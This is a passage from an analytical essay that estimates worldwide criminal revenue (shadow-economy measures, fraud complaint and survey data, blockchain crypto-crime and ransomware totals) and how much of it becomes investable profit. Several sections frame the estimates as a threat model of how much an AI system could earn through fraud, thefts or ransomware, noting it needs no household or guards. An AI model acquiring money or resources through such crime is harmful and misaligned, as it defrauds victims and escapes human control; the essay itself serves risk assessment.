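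Newer methods haven't settled the matter either. For the Czech Republic, estimates for 2008 include 15.2 percent from MIMIC, 17.6 percent from a comparison of what households earn and spend, and 23.2 percent from a currency method. The statistical office's adjustment a few years later was 8.1 percent. *Estimating the Size of the Shadow Economy*, by Schneider and Buehn (2013), acknowledges that no ideal method exists. *Measuring the unobservable*, a more recent econometric study, describes the statistical offices as the best source on size, though it uses its own model. That seems right for countries with good statistics. For many others, a factor of two or three either way is a reasonable allowance for error.

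### A ceiling that is too high and has holes

Even a perfect estimate of the shadow economy would be a loose upper limit on criminal income. People such as builders, farmers and shopkeepers earn most of the $12 trillion, and they spend most of what they earn on living expenses. An AI system could earn part of the total by selling undeclared services, but it would have to do the work those services require.

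The criminal part of the shadow economy is hard to isolate, and estimates for Germany vary widely. Schneider's 2016 reply puts illegal activities at 4.3 to 4.8 percent of German GDP in 2005, but the parts of its breakdown add up to more than the total. The 2021 paper puts them at 1.2 percent for 2009 to 2015. According to Feige, Germany's statisticians add 0.1 percent to GDP for illegal production. Other European statistical offices add as much as 1 percent, mainly for drugs and prostitution.

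Applying these shares to the whole world gives only a rough idea of the amounts. Illegal activities make up about 7 percent of the German shadow economy in Schneider's later breakdown and up to 30 percent in the earlier one. Seven percent of $12 trillion is roughly $0.8 trillion, and 30 percent is $3.6 trillion. An official-style adjustment of 1 percent of world GDP would be about $1 trillion. All three amounts are below the $6 trillion allowance.

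Estimates of the shadow economy also leave out much of the crime that an AI system would be most likely to commit. National accountants exclude fraud, like theft, because it moves money without producing anything. A country with no undeclared work could still lose 5 percent of its GDP to fraud every year.

Cash-based estimates may include some stolen money by accident, since Medina and Schneider acknowledge that the data don't distinguish a drug dealer's banknotes from those of a builder working off the books. But a fraud paid by bank transfer or a theft of cryptocurrency need not involve banknotes, so the $12 trillion isn't an upper bound for these crimes. Any such bound has to be based on victims' losses.

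## Estimating fraud and cybercrime losses

Estimates of victims' losses come from complaints to the authorities, surveys of the public, and models that companies and campaign groups build from other people's figures. For 2025, they range from about $16 billion, the amount reported to one American agency, to $579 billion worldwide, and some claims about the "cost of cybercrime" reach trillions. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the estimates count and from guesses about unreported losses.

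### Complaints to the authorities

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects victims' reports of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and losses of $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. Fraud accounts for $17.7 billion of the losses. Fake investments cost victims $8.6 billion, and business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or colleague to redirect a payment, cost $3.0 billion. Complaints came from more than 200 countries, but people outside the United States reported only about $1.6 billion of the losses, so the total consists almost entirely of losses reported from the United States.

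The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps its own database of fraud reports. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* gives the FTC's latest total. Adding this to the FBI's figure would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including IC3.

Complaint totals are a fairly good minimum estimate of losses. IC3's analysts remove duplicates where they can and adjust some of the losses, though they can't verify every claim. Criminals also don't keep all the money that victims report losing. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the FBI tried to have banks freeze $1.16 billion and succeeded with $679 million, or about 4 percent of reported fraud losses.

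Losses reported to IC3 have tripled since 2021, when they were $6.9 billion. Some of the increase could come from victims reporting losses more often, but the FTC's data on people aged 60 and over suggest that larger losses per victim explain much of it. In the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), the number of reports with a loss rose by 59 percent between 2020 and 2024, while the money lost quadrupled from $600 million to $2.4 billion. Losses reached $3 billion in 2025. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), the 6 percent of victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70 percent of the money.

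Complaints that mention artificial intelligence account for $893 million of the FBI's total, or about 4 percent. This is a poor measure of how much AI helps criminals, because it could include losses from fake investments in AI companies, and victims often can't tell whether software wrote the messages that fooled them.

### One answer worth $10 billion

A survey can reach victims who never filed a complaint, but *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) explains why its dollar total may be worthless. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey meant to represent 200 million, so each respondent stands for 200,000 people. If one person falsely reports losing $50,000, the national estimate rises by $10 billion. Errors in the other direction can't cancel this out, because a victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500.

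In the FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft, which reached 4,917 people, researchers threw out two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated total and more than tripled it. One respondent had tried to report a $999,999 theft of intellectual property as identity theft. Even after such checks, the FTC's estimates were $47 billion for 2004, $15.6 billion for 2006 and $54 billion for 2008. Actual losses may have changed over those years, but they are unlikely to have fallen by two thirds and then more than tripled.

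Honest answers cause trouble too, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. Florêncio and Herley describe this with a Pareto distribution, a formula that economists often use for wealth. The share W that belongs to the top fraction P of people is:

W = P^((α − 2) ÷ (α − 1))

The closer α is to 2, the more concentrated the losses are. For the wealth of American households, α is about 2.32. Suppose a crime affects 2 percent of people and a survey of 1,000 finds 20 victims, each of whom is 5 percent of the group. If losses are as concentrated as wealth, the top 5 percent of victims account for 0.05^0.242, or 48 percent, of the money, so almost half of the national estimate comes from one person's answer. Losses in an older set of IC3 complaints were even more concentrated. By the same formula, the top 1 percent of victims accounted for 78 percent of the total.

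National crime surveys use much larger samples, but even these can be too small. The US Justice Department questioned 56,480 people for its 2008 identity theft survey. Only about 0.2 percent of them, a little over 100, had responded to a phishing message or call, meant to trick people into giving up passwords or account details. Florêncio and Herley calculate that a survey would need more than a million people to measure phishing as accurately as this one measured card fraud.

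Surveys can also underestimate losses. A random sample of 1,000 American households has only about a one in ten chance of including any of the richest 0.01 percent, who own about 11 percent of the wealth. Similarly, a fraud survey can easily miss the few people who lost a million dollars each. Florêncio and Herley put more weight on errors that raise the total, since these have no upper limit, and conclude that no one should trust the cybercrime surveys they examined. That seems fair for the dollar totals, but surveys are more useful for learning whether victims told anyone.

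### Adjusting for victims who never complain

An analysis of several FTC surveys found that only 4.8 percent of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. Most of the losses were small, with a median of $100 in the 2017 survey. To avoid relying on victims' memories, the economist Devesh Raval checked which customers in the records of nine FTC cases appeared in the complaint database. He found that 2.0 percent had complained in cases with an average loss below $1,000, compared with 6.7 percent in cases with a higher average.

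The FTC uses Raval's rates to estimate what is missing from its own data. For 2024 it had reports of $154 million from people who lost less than $1,000 and $12.6 billion from people who lost more. It divides each sum by the matching rate:

$154 million ÷ 0.02 = $7.7 billion

$12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 = $188 billion

Together these come to about $196 billion, roughly 15 times what victims reported.

None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet such losses dominate the complaints. People who lose their retirement savings have much more reason to complain than people who lose $1,500. The FTC therefore also gives a lower estimate of $31.3 billion, which assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. The gap between the two estimates implies that about $11.8 billion of the reported money came from these large losses, which makes it possible to try other reporting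 rates.

| Share of losses of $10,000 or more that victims report | Estimated US fraud losses in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 100% | $31 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 20% | $79 billion |
| 6.7% | $196 billion |

Some people surely hide large losses out of shame, so the true figure is probably above $31 billion. The $196 billion looks too high, partly because people are more likely to complain about large losses. In addition, the customers Raval studied had bought something from companies that the FTC later pursued, and some of them may never have felt cheated. Victims of outright theft usually find out, so they may complain more often than those customers did.

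*Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports estimated 2025 losses of $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion for people aged 60 and over, up from a range of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. Reported losses for all ages rose by about a quarter, so the same method would give roughly $40 billion to $245 billion for everyone.

*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, gives a single estimate of US losses in 2025. Its figure of $148.2 billion is a little over seven times the FBI's total. The group applies about the same multiple to cryptocurrency losses, to losses involving AI and, in its earlier report *The Scam Economy* (2026), to the total for 2024. The 25.8 percent growth in losses it reports is therefore just the growth in losses reported to the FBI. A multiple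 of seven implies that victims report about 14 percent of their losses, which is possible but no better established than the FTC's rates.

### Verafin's scams and bank fraud

Nasdaq Verafin divides its estimate of $579.4 billion in fraud losses for 2025 into $62 billion of scams and $517.4 billion of bank fraud. In a scam, someone deceives the victim into making the payment. Bank fraud mainly covers payments the account holder never approved and frauds by a bank's own customers.

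The $62 billion appears to include little beyond reported losses. Verafin describes its fraud figures as estimates of "confirmed and reported losses" and names IC3 among its sources. Its scam figures for the Americas add up to $20.7 billion, almost exactly the FBI's total, even though the Americas also include Canada, Brazil and Mexico. Including unreported losses would make the world total larger.

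Bank fraud is more than eight times as large in Verafin's model, but we can't check that estimate against complaints. When a thief uses a stolen card, the bank often refunds the customer, who then has little reason to contact the FBI. IC3 received reports of only $283 million in card and check fraud, while Verafin estimates $58 billion for the Americas.

Payments from one account to another make up about $439 billion of the bank fraud, so the total depends mostly on that figure. Verafin's methodology lists many sources but doesn't identify which ones the figure came from or explain whether it excludes money that banks recovered. The estimate deserves some weight because banks see frauds that the police never hear about, but an error of a factor of two or three wouldn't be surprising.

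In its favor, the fraud total leaves out tax evasion and corruption, which Verafin's $4.4 trillion includes. It also leaves out embezzlement, counterfeit goods and industrial espionage.

### Why cybercrime costs reach the trillions

Claims about the total cost of cybercrime have long varied enormously. Florêncio and Herley collected several made within about two years around 2009. A Cisco security expert put losses at $560 million, an official at a European security organization put damage at $100 billion, and AT&T's security chief told the US Senate that cybercriminals' revenues were about $1 trillion. The largest figure is nearly 1,800 times the smallest.

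The security researcher Ross Anderson and co-authors proposed separating four amounts: what criminals receive, what victims lose directly, what society loses indirectly, and what everyone spends on defense. These can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, a thief takes $100 from an online bank account and the owner spends $30 sorting out the problem, for a direct loss of $130. Other customers hear about the theft and go back to using branches, an indirect loss of $50 to the bank. Banks then spend $400 on security against similar thefts.

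| Amount | In the example |
|---|---|
| Criminal revenue | $100 |
| Direct loss | $130 |
| Indirect loss | $50 |
| Defense spending | $400 |
| Cost to society (the last three added together) | $580 |

The cost to society is nearly six times what the thief received. Criminal revenue is not a separate item in the sum because the direct loss already includes it. If the extra security stopped every theft, the thief would get nothing, but society would still pay $400 a year.

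Criminal revenue is what matters for an AI system's budget, and direct loss is usually the closest substitute, provided it includes losses that banks cover. In the FTC's 2006 survey, the median identity thief obtained $500 while the median victim lost nothing, presumably because someone else covered the loss.

*Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's summary of an October summit, puts spending on compliance with financial crime rules at "hundreds of billions of dollars a year". The figure comes from participants, and the organizers didn't verify it. If it is roughly right, banks and other firms may spend as much on fighting financial crime as fraudsters make.

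Righetti, who writes about AI risk, explained in an online comment why several of the trillion-dollar claims fail. In 2015 the head of the insurer Lloyd's put the cost of cybercrime to businesses at up to $400 billion a year. Within months a research firm forecast more than $2 trillion by 2019, and Microsoft's chief executive spoke of $3 trillion in market value destroyed in 2015. A fall in a company's share price makes its owners poorer, but no criminal receives the lost value. Righetti gives little credence to a newer claim of more than $3 trillion from the security firm eSentire, which has not published its method.

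McGuire's 2018 estimate of $1.5 trillion does come with a method. It includes $800 billion from illegal online markets, which may not be cybercrime in the usual sense, and Righetti couldn't establish where that figure came from. Another $500 billion is for corporate espionage, but a stolen design may cost its owner years of sales and earn the spy far less. McGuire also counts about $150 billion for stolen data, assuming thieves steal 600 million records a year, each worth $200. In 2010, the UN's crime office had estimated identity theft at $1 billion.

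### A range for what fraudsters receive

Righetti roughly estimates worldwide cybercrime at $30 billion to $300 billion a year. One calculation behind this range multiplies the FBI's figure by four, because the United States produces about a quarter of world GDP, and by two, to account for losses that victims don't report. The table applies the factor of four to the newer estimates. The FTC rows use the range of $40 billion to $245 billion for 2025.

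| Starting point | US losses | World total |
|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints from the United States, doubled | $39 billion | $150 billion |
| FTC method, every large loss reported | $40 billion | $160 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America | $148 billion | $590 billion |
| FTC method, 6.7% of large losses reported | $245 billion | $980 billion |
| Nasdaq Verafin, scams and bank fraud | not used | $580 billion |

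The factor of four may be too high, since Americans are rich and many fraudsters speak English. In Verafin's data, the Americas as a whole account for about a third of the world's scam losses, which suggests a factor nearer three. That would reduce the estimate in the second row to about $120 billion. But the complaint figures omit most of the fraud losses that banks absorb, so the first four rows leave out money that Verafin tries to include.

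Fraudsters worldwide receive an estimated $100 billion to $600 billion a year before costs, with perhaps an 80% chance that the true figure lies in this range. The lower end is better supported because it requires only modest under-reporting and almost no bank fraud. The upper end depends on how often people report very large losses and on Verafin's figure for account-to-account payments, and there is little evidence for either.

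A generous upper reference point is $1 trillion a year, which is slightly above the highest total in the table and less than 1 percent of world GDP. Ransomware and cryptocurrency thefts overlap only partly with these figures, but they can be counted more directly because they leave traces on public ledgers.

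## Reading blockchain estimates of crypto crime and ransomware

Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. The ledger shows the amount and the sending and receiving addresses, but not the owners' names. Analytics firms link some of these addresses to criminals and add up what those addresses receive. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) estimates a total of at least $154 billion for 2025, and TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) estimates $158 billion.

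Most of this money isn't criminal income. Scams, thefts and ransomware, the crimes an AI system could most easily commit, brought in about $18 billion by one firm's estimate and $39 billion by the other's.

### From one address to a total

Attribution, or putting a name to an address, usually starts with an address that someone has already tied to a crime. For example, a victim reports where a ransom went, or the police seize a server. Burns Koven (2026), of Chainalysis, testified to a US Senate committee that one payment to a scam operation can often lead investigators to hundreds of other victims' payments.

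*Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero, 2023) describes the usual way of finding the other payments. A Bitcoin transaction can spend from several addresses at once, and whoever makes it needs the private keys to all of them. So if a transaction spends from addresses A and B, the same person probably controls both, and the two are grouped in a cluster. If another transaction spends from B and C, C is added to that cluster.

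Suppose a victim reports paying $100 to address A, and the ledger shows that address B has received $200 from unknown senders and address C has received $300. An analyst who attributes all three addresses to the same criminals credits them with $600, based on one report. If the criminals then move $100 from A to C, the deposits add up to $700, and the analyst has to exclude that transfer to avoid counting the same money twice. Of the 12 studies that Gomez and colleagues surveyed, only two tried to remove this kind of double counting.

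Gomez and colleagues tested how much such choices matter for estimates of CryptoLocker's revenue. CryptoLocker was an early form of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Starting from four known addresses, they estimated revenue of $305,080 with every clustering filter on and $26.4 billion with none. At least one of the four addresses seems to have been an account at a service such as an exchange, so the unfiltered cluster grew to 12.8 million addresses, presumably including those of many unrelated customers.

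They also found a large underestimate. DeadBolt, ransomware that attacks network storage devices, releases each victim's decryption key on the blockchain after payment, which let the researchers find nearly all of the payments. These totaled $2.47 million, 39 times the $63,000 received by the 34 paid addresses they had collected by scanning the internet.

Any analyst would notice the $26 billion mistake, but nothing would alert them to missing payments. Clustering found no additional addresses for 40 percent of the 141 criminal groups in the study, so undercounting is probably the more common error for any single group. The technique also depends on how Bitcoin works. An ordinary transfer on Ethereum or TRON has only one sender, so analysts have to rely on other clues. Criminals increasingly use stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, and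 these mostly move on networks like Ethereum and TRON. Stablecoins made up 84 percent of the verified fraud payments that TRM Labs traced in 2025.

The firms call their totals lower bounds because they leave out addresses the firms haven't identified. But the money an identified address receives can exceed its owner's income. A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with later investors' money, so some of the $6.1 billion TRM Labs found going into pyramid and Ponzi schemes in 2025 must have gone back to investors. Classification adds smaller errors. The *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) from BlockSec, another analytics firm, acknowledges that the firm classifies everything a company receives under the company's main type of business, even if the company has several.

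### The $154 billion and the ruble token

The largest overstatement comes from sanctions, because Chainalysis counts money received by sanctioned companies and governments as illicit. These receipts rose by 694 percent in 2025. Chainalysis' *Crypto Sanctions* (2026) reports that A7A5, a stablecoin backed by Russian rubles, processed $93.3 billion in less than a year. Russian businesses use it to reach foreign markets despite sanctions.

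Suppose a Russian importer spends $100 of ordinary sales revenue on A7A5 tokens and uses them to pay a foreign supplier for machine parts. The payment may break sanctions, but as with misinvoiced trade, the money already belongs to the business that moves it, and no criminal has gained $100 at a victim's expense. If the tokens pass through two intermediaries on the way to the supplier, the ledger shows $300 of transfers.

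Taking A7A5 out of the $154 billion leaves about $61 billion. We can also estimate what remains without any sanctioned entities. Torpey, in *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*, gives Chainalysis's revised total for 2024 as $57.2 billion. Let S be the part of this that went to sanctioned entities, in billions of dollars. A rise of 694 percent multiplies S by 7.94, so if all other illicit receipts stayed level:

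7.94 × S + (57.2 − S) = 154

This gives S = 13.9. Sanctioned entities would then have received about $111 billion in 2025, leaving about $43 billion for everyone else. If everyone else's receipts had grown by 10 percent, they would have been about $48 billion.

Counting sanctioned entities also makes the total depend on legal decisions. If a government sanctions an exchange in June, payments through it count as illicit from then on, even if they would have counted as ordinary in May. TRM Labs attributes the rise in its own sanctions figure largely to new sanctions on big entities and to better identification of addresses belonging to already sanctioned parties.

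### Two similar totals with different contents

The totals from Chainalysis and TRM Labs differ by less than 3 percent, but they agree much less on what the money was.

| 2025 | Chainalysis | TRM Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Published total | $154 billion | $158 billion |
| A7A5 token | $93.3 billion | $72 billion |
| Total without A7A5 | $61 billion | $86 billion |
| Total without any sanctioned entities | $43–48 billion (estimated above) | $65 billion |

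TRM Labs puts all sanctions-related receipts at $93 billion, which is easy to confuse with Chainalysis's $93.3 billion for the token alone. Without the token, TRM's total is about 40 percent higher than Chainalysis's.

The A7A5 figures may be $21 billion apart because the firms used different cut-off dates, or because one removed more of the transfers between addresses with the same owner. Wash trading, in which traders pass a token around in circles to make it look popular, could also contribute to the gap. TRM Labs estimates that it probably made up about 34 percent of A7A5's trading volume. But removing 34 percent from Chainalysis's figure would give about $62 billion, which is below TRM's $72 billion, so wash trading doesn't exactly account for the difference. An outside researcher could probably find the cause, since every transfer of the token between addresses is on a public ledger.

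TRM Labs acknowledges that the token's volumes "do not exclusively represent sanctions evasion". It also links $39 billion to the wallets of A7, a Kremlin-backed payment platform. This figure and the $72 billion seem to overlap, because they add up to $111 billion, more than TRM's total for all sanctioned parties.

Once both firms' sanctions figures are excluded, TRM Labs's total is higher than Chainalysis's, mostly because of scams. TRM estimates that fraud schemes received $35 billion in 2025. It had verified $23 billion of that, and the other $12 billion came from complaints by the public. Chainalysis had identified at least $14 billion by January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*. About half of the $21 billion difference comes from TRM's decision to include unverified complaints.

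The firms differ more in some smaller categories. Chainalysis counts more than $3 billion in transfers to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and its proxy networks in 2025, but TRM Labs puts all illicit Iranian crypto activity at about $580 million. Chainalysis may be including more groups outside Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion of the more than $82 billion in crypto laundered in 2025. TRM's figure for Chinese-language escrow services and underground banks is $103 billion. Its inclusion of escrow services, which hold money until a deal is complete, probably explains much of the gap. These laundering figures are not extra income on top of the $154 billion or $158 billion.

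### Revisions that change the trend

Chainalysis usually raises its estimates a year later, after identifying more addresses and adding their past receipts.

| Chainalysis estimate | First published | A year later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All illicit receipts, 2022 | $20.6 billion | $39.6 billion | 92% |
| All illicit receipts, 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | 90% |
| All illicit receipts, 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion | 40% |
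| Scams, 2024 | $9.9 billion | $12 billion | 21% |
| Ransomware, 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | 10% |

These revisions can reverse a trend. When Chainalysis published *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, receipts seemed to have fallen from $46.1 billion in 2023 to $40.9 billion in 2024. The report warned that 2024 was probably still a record year, and the later estimate of $57.2 billion supported this. Comparing the first estimates for each year is usually fairer. By that measure, scam receipts rose by about 40 percent in 2025, from $9.9 billion to $14 billion, rather than the 17 percent in the PYMNTS headline. This comparison is fair only if the firm found new addresses equally quickly in both years.

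Much of the increase in Chainalysis's revised estimate for 2023 came from vendors connected to Huione, a Cambodian conglomerate whose payment business, according to TRM Labs, served scam networks. Some of what such vendors receive is money that scammers have already taken from victims, so the large revisions to the overall totals don't necessarily mean that criminals earned twice as much as Chainalysis first thought.

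The 40 or 90 percent increase should also apply to only $61 billion of the $154 billion, because the rest is A7A5 transfers, which are already visible and leave little to discover. The increase would bring that $61 billion to between about $85 billion and $115 billion.

TRM Labs also expects its figures to rise. Its current series falls from $75.4 billion in 2022 to $73.3 billion in 2023 and $64.5 billion in 2024, while Chainalysis's revised totals rise from $39.6 billion to $57.2 billion over the same period. The two firms therefore disagree about whether crypto crime was growing before A7A5 appeared.

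### Scams, thefts and ransomware

Estimates for separate crimes are more useful for judging how much an AI system could take. Chainalysis estimates $14 billion for scams in 2025 and expects that figure to exceed $17 billion as it identifies more addresses. Burns Koven gave the senators $17 billion as the estimate for the year, so both figures are used for the same crimes.

The firms agree more closely about thefts, probably because a large theft from an exchange is hard to hide. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports Chainalysis's count of more than $3.4 billion stolen in 2025, about 59 percent of it by North Korea. TRM Labs counts $2.87 billion, half of it from the exchange Bybit, and attributes $1.92 billion to North Korea. Thefts in 2026 have already passed both totals. *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (Chainalysis, 2026) covers a single theft almost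 twice as large as Chainalysis's total for 2025. *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (Chainalysis, 2026) describes how hackers used a software bug to exchange worthless tokens for bitcoin. Together the two thefts come to $6.7 billion.

Ransomware brings in much less. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) lists Chainalysis's totals for 2019 to 2023, and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives the later totals.

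| Year | Ransomware payments |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $220 million |
| 2020 | $905 million |
| 2021 | $983 million |
| 2022 | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million, likely to reach $900 million |

The fall from 2024 to 2025 may also result from late attribution, since the first estimate for 2024 was $813 million. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000 in 2025, which helped keep the total steady even though a smaller share of victims paid.

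The latest full-year total is for 2025, but attacks have continued in 2026. Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims, warned in its quarterly report *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) in October that several groups were phoning and emailing senior partners at American law firms to trick them into causing a data breach. Coveware expects the campaign to affect most of the 100 largest American law firms. That could raise the year's payments or only add to the number of victims who refuse to pay.

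No single group collects the whole ransomware total. Developers often lease their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and take a share of each ransom. Cable and colleagues cite research that found affiliates of LockBit, one of the best-known groups, kept 80 percent of each ransom.

The scams, thefts and ransomware payments that Chainalysis identified for 2025 add up to about $18 billion, or 12 percent of its $154 billion total. Combining TRM's figures for scams and thefts with Chainalysis's ransomware figure gives about $39 billion.

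### Crime outside the count

Blockchain ledgers don't record cash or bank transfers, so these totals leave out most of the fraud in the previous section. They also omit some crime that reaches a ledger. If a fraudster receives $100 by bank transfer and then buys bitcoin with it, TRM Labs excludes the $100 because the purchase looks like any other. TRM's estimate adds up transfers on five blockchains and the value of known hacks. Privacy coins such as Monero are even harder to measure because they hide the details of transactions.

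Thomson Reuters adds that analytics firms sometimes lack permission to include police investigations in their data. Its comparison of the firms' totals with the FBI's seems to contain a mistake. It gives $16.6 billion as the FBI's figure for crypto scams in 2024, but the growth rate in the FBI's 2025 report implies that this was the FBI's total for all internet crime.

Money can also leave the blockchain and return without a visible link to its source. US prosecutors allege that Prince Group, a Cambodian organization accused of running scam compounds, laundered fraud money partly through bitcoin mining companies. TRM Labs thinks the group probably converted victims' payments into ordinary money and spent it on mining equipment. A mining company's new coins don't come from any victim's address, so connecting them to the fraud required evidence from outside the blockchain.

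### Who buys the data

Chainalysis sells its tools to police forces, tax agencies, banks and crypto exchanges. Like Nasdaq Verafin, it benefits if crime looks large, so it has a reason to prefer a broad definition of "illicit". The $154 billion headline is better marketing than $61 billion would have been. But false accusations can also damage such a firm, because investigators use its labels to build cases and exchanges use them to screen customers. Commercial pressure could therefore lead a firm to count many categories of activity as illicit while being careful about which addresses it assigns to them.

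Exchanges usually prefer a low figure. ICIJ's *Tracing firms say Binance's clean up claims left out key crime stats* reports that Binance cited Chainalysis data to claim that its "direct exposure to illicit flows" had fallen by at least 96 percent since early 2023. The tracing firms objected that Binance had omitted important figures. If a thief sends $100 through one unlabeled address before it reaches an exchange, that money adds nothing to the exchange's direct exposure.

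Secrecy seems a more serious problem than bias. Cable and colleagues note that the firms don't publish their lists of criminal addresses or explain in detail how they identify ransomware payments, possibly because they are still helping the police with investigations. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the calculation or see which addresses caused a revision.

### Checks from seized servers and leaked chats

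Researchers can sometimes compare the firms' data with criminals' own records. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) tested Chainalysis against the records of three services that the police had seized: two illegal online markets and a mixer, which blends customers' coins to obscure where they came from. Depending on the service and the measure, Chainalysis's attribution was between about 25 and 95 percent accurate. Fewer than 0.5 percent of its attributions were false positives, so the low scores must mostly reflect what it missed. Lubbertsen and colleagues call the data a "reliable lower bound".

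This is good evidence that an address Chainalysis links to a criminal service usually belongs to it. It doesn't establish that the money was income, and three seized services may not be typical. When the researchers added a second firm's data, they found the results hard to generalize.

Cable and colleagues built an independent dataset of ransomware payments, partly by extending earlier research on leaked chats from Conti, a large ransomware group. The chats contained 666 cryptocurrency addresses. More than 70 percent of the Conti payments in that research came from one cluster of addresses, which probably belonged to a company that negotiates and pays ransoms for victims. By following the cluster's other payments and then looking for similar ones nearby, Cable and colleagues found $677 million in ransoms that were missing from the main public dataset.

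With the payments already in that dataset, the total was $917 million for 2016 to 2023. Chainalysis's totals for 2019 to 2023 add up to about $3.8 billion, so the public data support roughly a quarter of that amount. The rest could be real, since Chainalysis gets information from police forces and incident response companies, but outsiders can't verify it. Even the public dataset isn't fully independent, because the researchers used another analytics firm's labels to build it.

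Leaked data can also go directly into the commercial totals. TRM Labs used leaked internal messages from A7 to identify wallets that had handled at least $56 billion. Using a leak this way improves the estimate, but the same leak can't then serve as an outside check on it.

The lowest score in the Delft researchers' test allows a rough correction for missing addresses. If the firms saw only a quarter of the money that criminals take directly in cryptocurrency, the $39 billion for scams, thefts and ransomware would become about $160 billion a year. This is generous for thefts, which exchanges usually notice, but the true total could be higher, because the test covered only services that the police had already found. Even if none of the $160 billion overlapped with the fraud estimates, adding it to the $600 billion at the top of their range would give $760 billion, which is below the upper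 reference point of $1 trillion.

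## Converting criminal revenue into investable profit

The $1 trillion reference point for fraud and similar crimes is revenue, and no criminal can invest all of it. A gang first has to cover its costs, make the money usable and keep it from the police and from other criminals. One formula combines these deductions:

net = gross × (1 − c) × (1 − f) × (1 − s)

Here c is the share of revenue spent on operating costs, f is the share of the remainder spent on laundering, and s is the share of what is then left that the gang loses to seizure or theft.

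Suppose a gang takes in $1 billion, and the rates are illustrative, not measured. Operating costs (c) take 40 percent, or $400 million, which leaves $600 million. Laundering (f) takes 15 percent of that, or $90 million, which leaves $510 million. Seizure and theft (s) take 10 percent of that, or $51 million, which leaves $459 million. Adding the three rates and deducting 65 percent from revenue would leave $350 million, which is too low because a launderer doesn't charge a fee on money the gang has already spent.

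The gang's members also have living expenses. If they spend half of the $459 million on themselves, their net investable profit is about $230 million. An AI system has no household to support, so its investable profit could be the full $459 million.

Operating costs could change the result the most. Cutting the laundering rate from 15 to 7 percent raises the net figure to $502 million, while cutting operating costs from 40 to 10 percent raises it to $689 million.

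### The accounts of a Chicago gang

Criminals rarely leave usable financial records, but around 1990 the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh obtained the notebooks of a Chicago gang that sold crack cocaine. In 2000, he and the economist Steven Levitt published an analysis of the gang's finances. Pietschmann and Walker reproduce the figures for an average month in the third of the four years the notebooks cover.

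| Item | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Revenue from drug sales, members' dues and extortion | 32,000 |
| Cocaine bought wholesale | 5,000 |
| Fees to the parent organization | 5,000 |
| Hired fighters and weapons | 1,600 |
| Other costs, including funerals | 2,400 |
| Wages of officers and street sellers | 9,500 |
| Left for the gang's leader | 8,500 |

Operating costs were 73 percent of revenue, compared with 40 percent in the example. The leader kept about $100,000 a year. Pietschmann and Walker put ordinary living expenses at about $20,000 in 1990, which would leave roughly $80,000, or 21 percent of revenue, before any laundering.

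The street sellers had nothing to invest. They earned about $3.30 an hour, less than the minimum wage, and most also held legal jobs. In Managua, by contrast, people in the drug trade earned much more than the local median wage.

The gang was one of about a hundred branches of a larger organization, the Black Disciples. Pietschmann and Walker applied the branch's pay scale to all of them and added 20 people at the top who earned about $500,000 each. On these assumptions, a network of 5,420 people paid out $31.5 million a year, of which $17.6 million exceeded living expenses. Only 120 people, or 2 percent of the network, held that surplus. The other branches may have paid differently, but the estimate suggests that even a large criminal organization may produce little investable money.

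Criminals' operating costs are often income for other criminals. The branch paid 16 percent of its revenue to the parent organization for the right to sell in its territory. Ransomware developers also take a share of revenue, but the affiliates who carry out the attacks keep the larger share. If every group had used LockBit's split in 2025, with 80 percent going to affiliates, developers would have received $164 million of the identified payments and affiliates $656 million.

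The people who work the phones and keyboards are only part of a scam compound's expenses. The operator also has to house and guard them, and may have to pay for protection from the police. An AI that wrote the messages itself could operate without the dormitories and guards.

### Cocaine profits and the number of people who share them

The formula also helps explain why only about $53 billion of the $84 billion "gross profit" from cocaine in 2009 was available for laundering. Pietschmann and Walker concede in a footnote that "value-added" might be the more correct term for the $84 billion, since traffickers had other expenses.

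About $54 billion of the $84 billion came from retail sales and $30 billion from wholesale trade. Wholesalers still had slightly more available to launder than retailers, $28 billion compared with $25 billion, because far fewer people shared the money.

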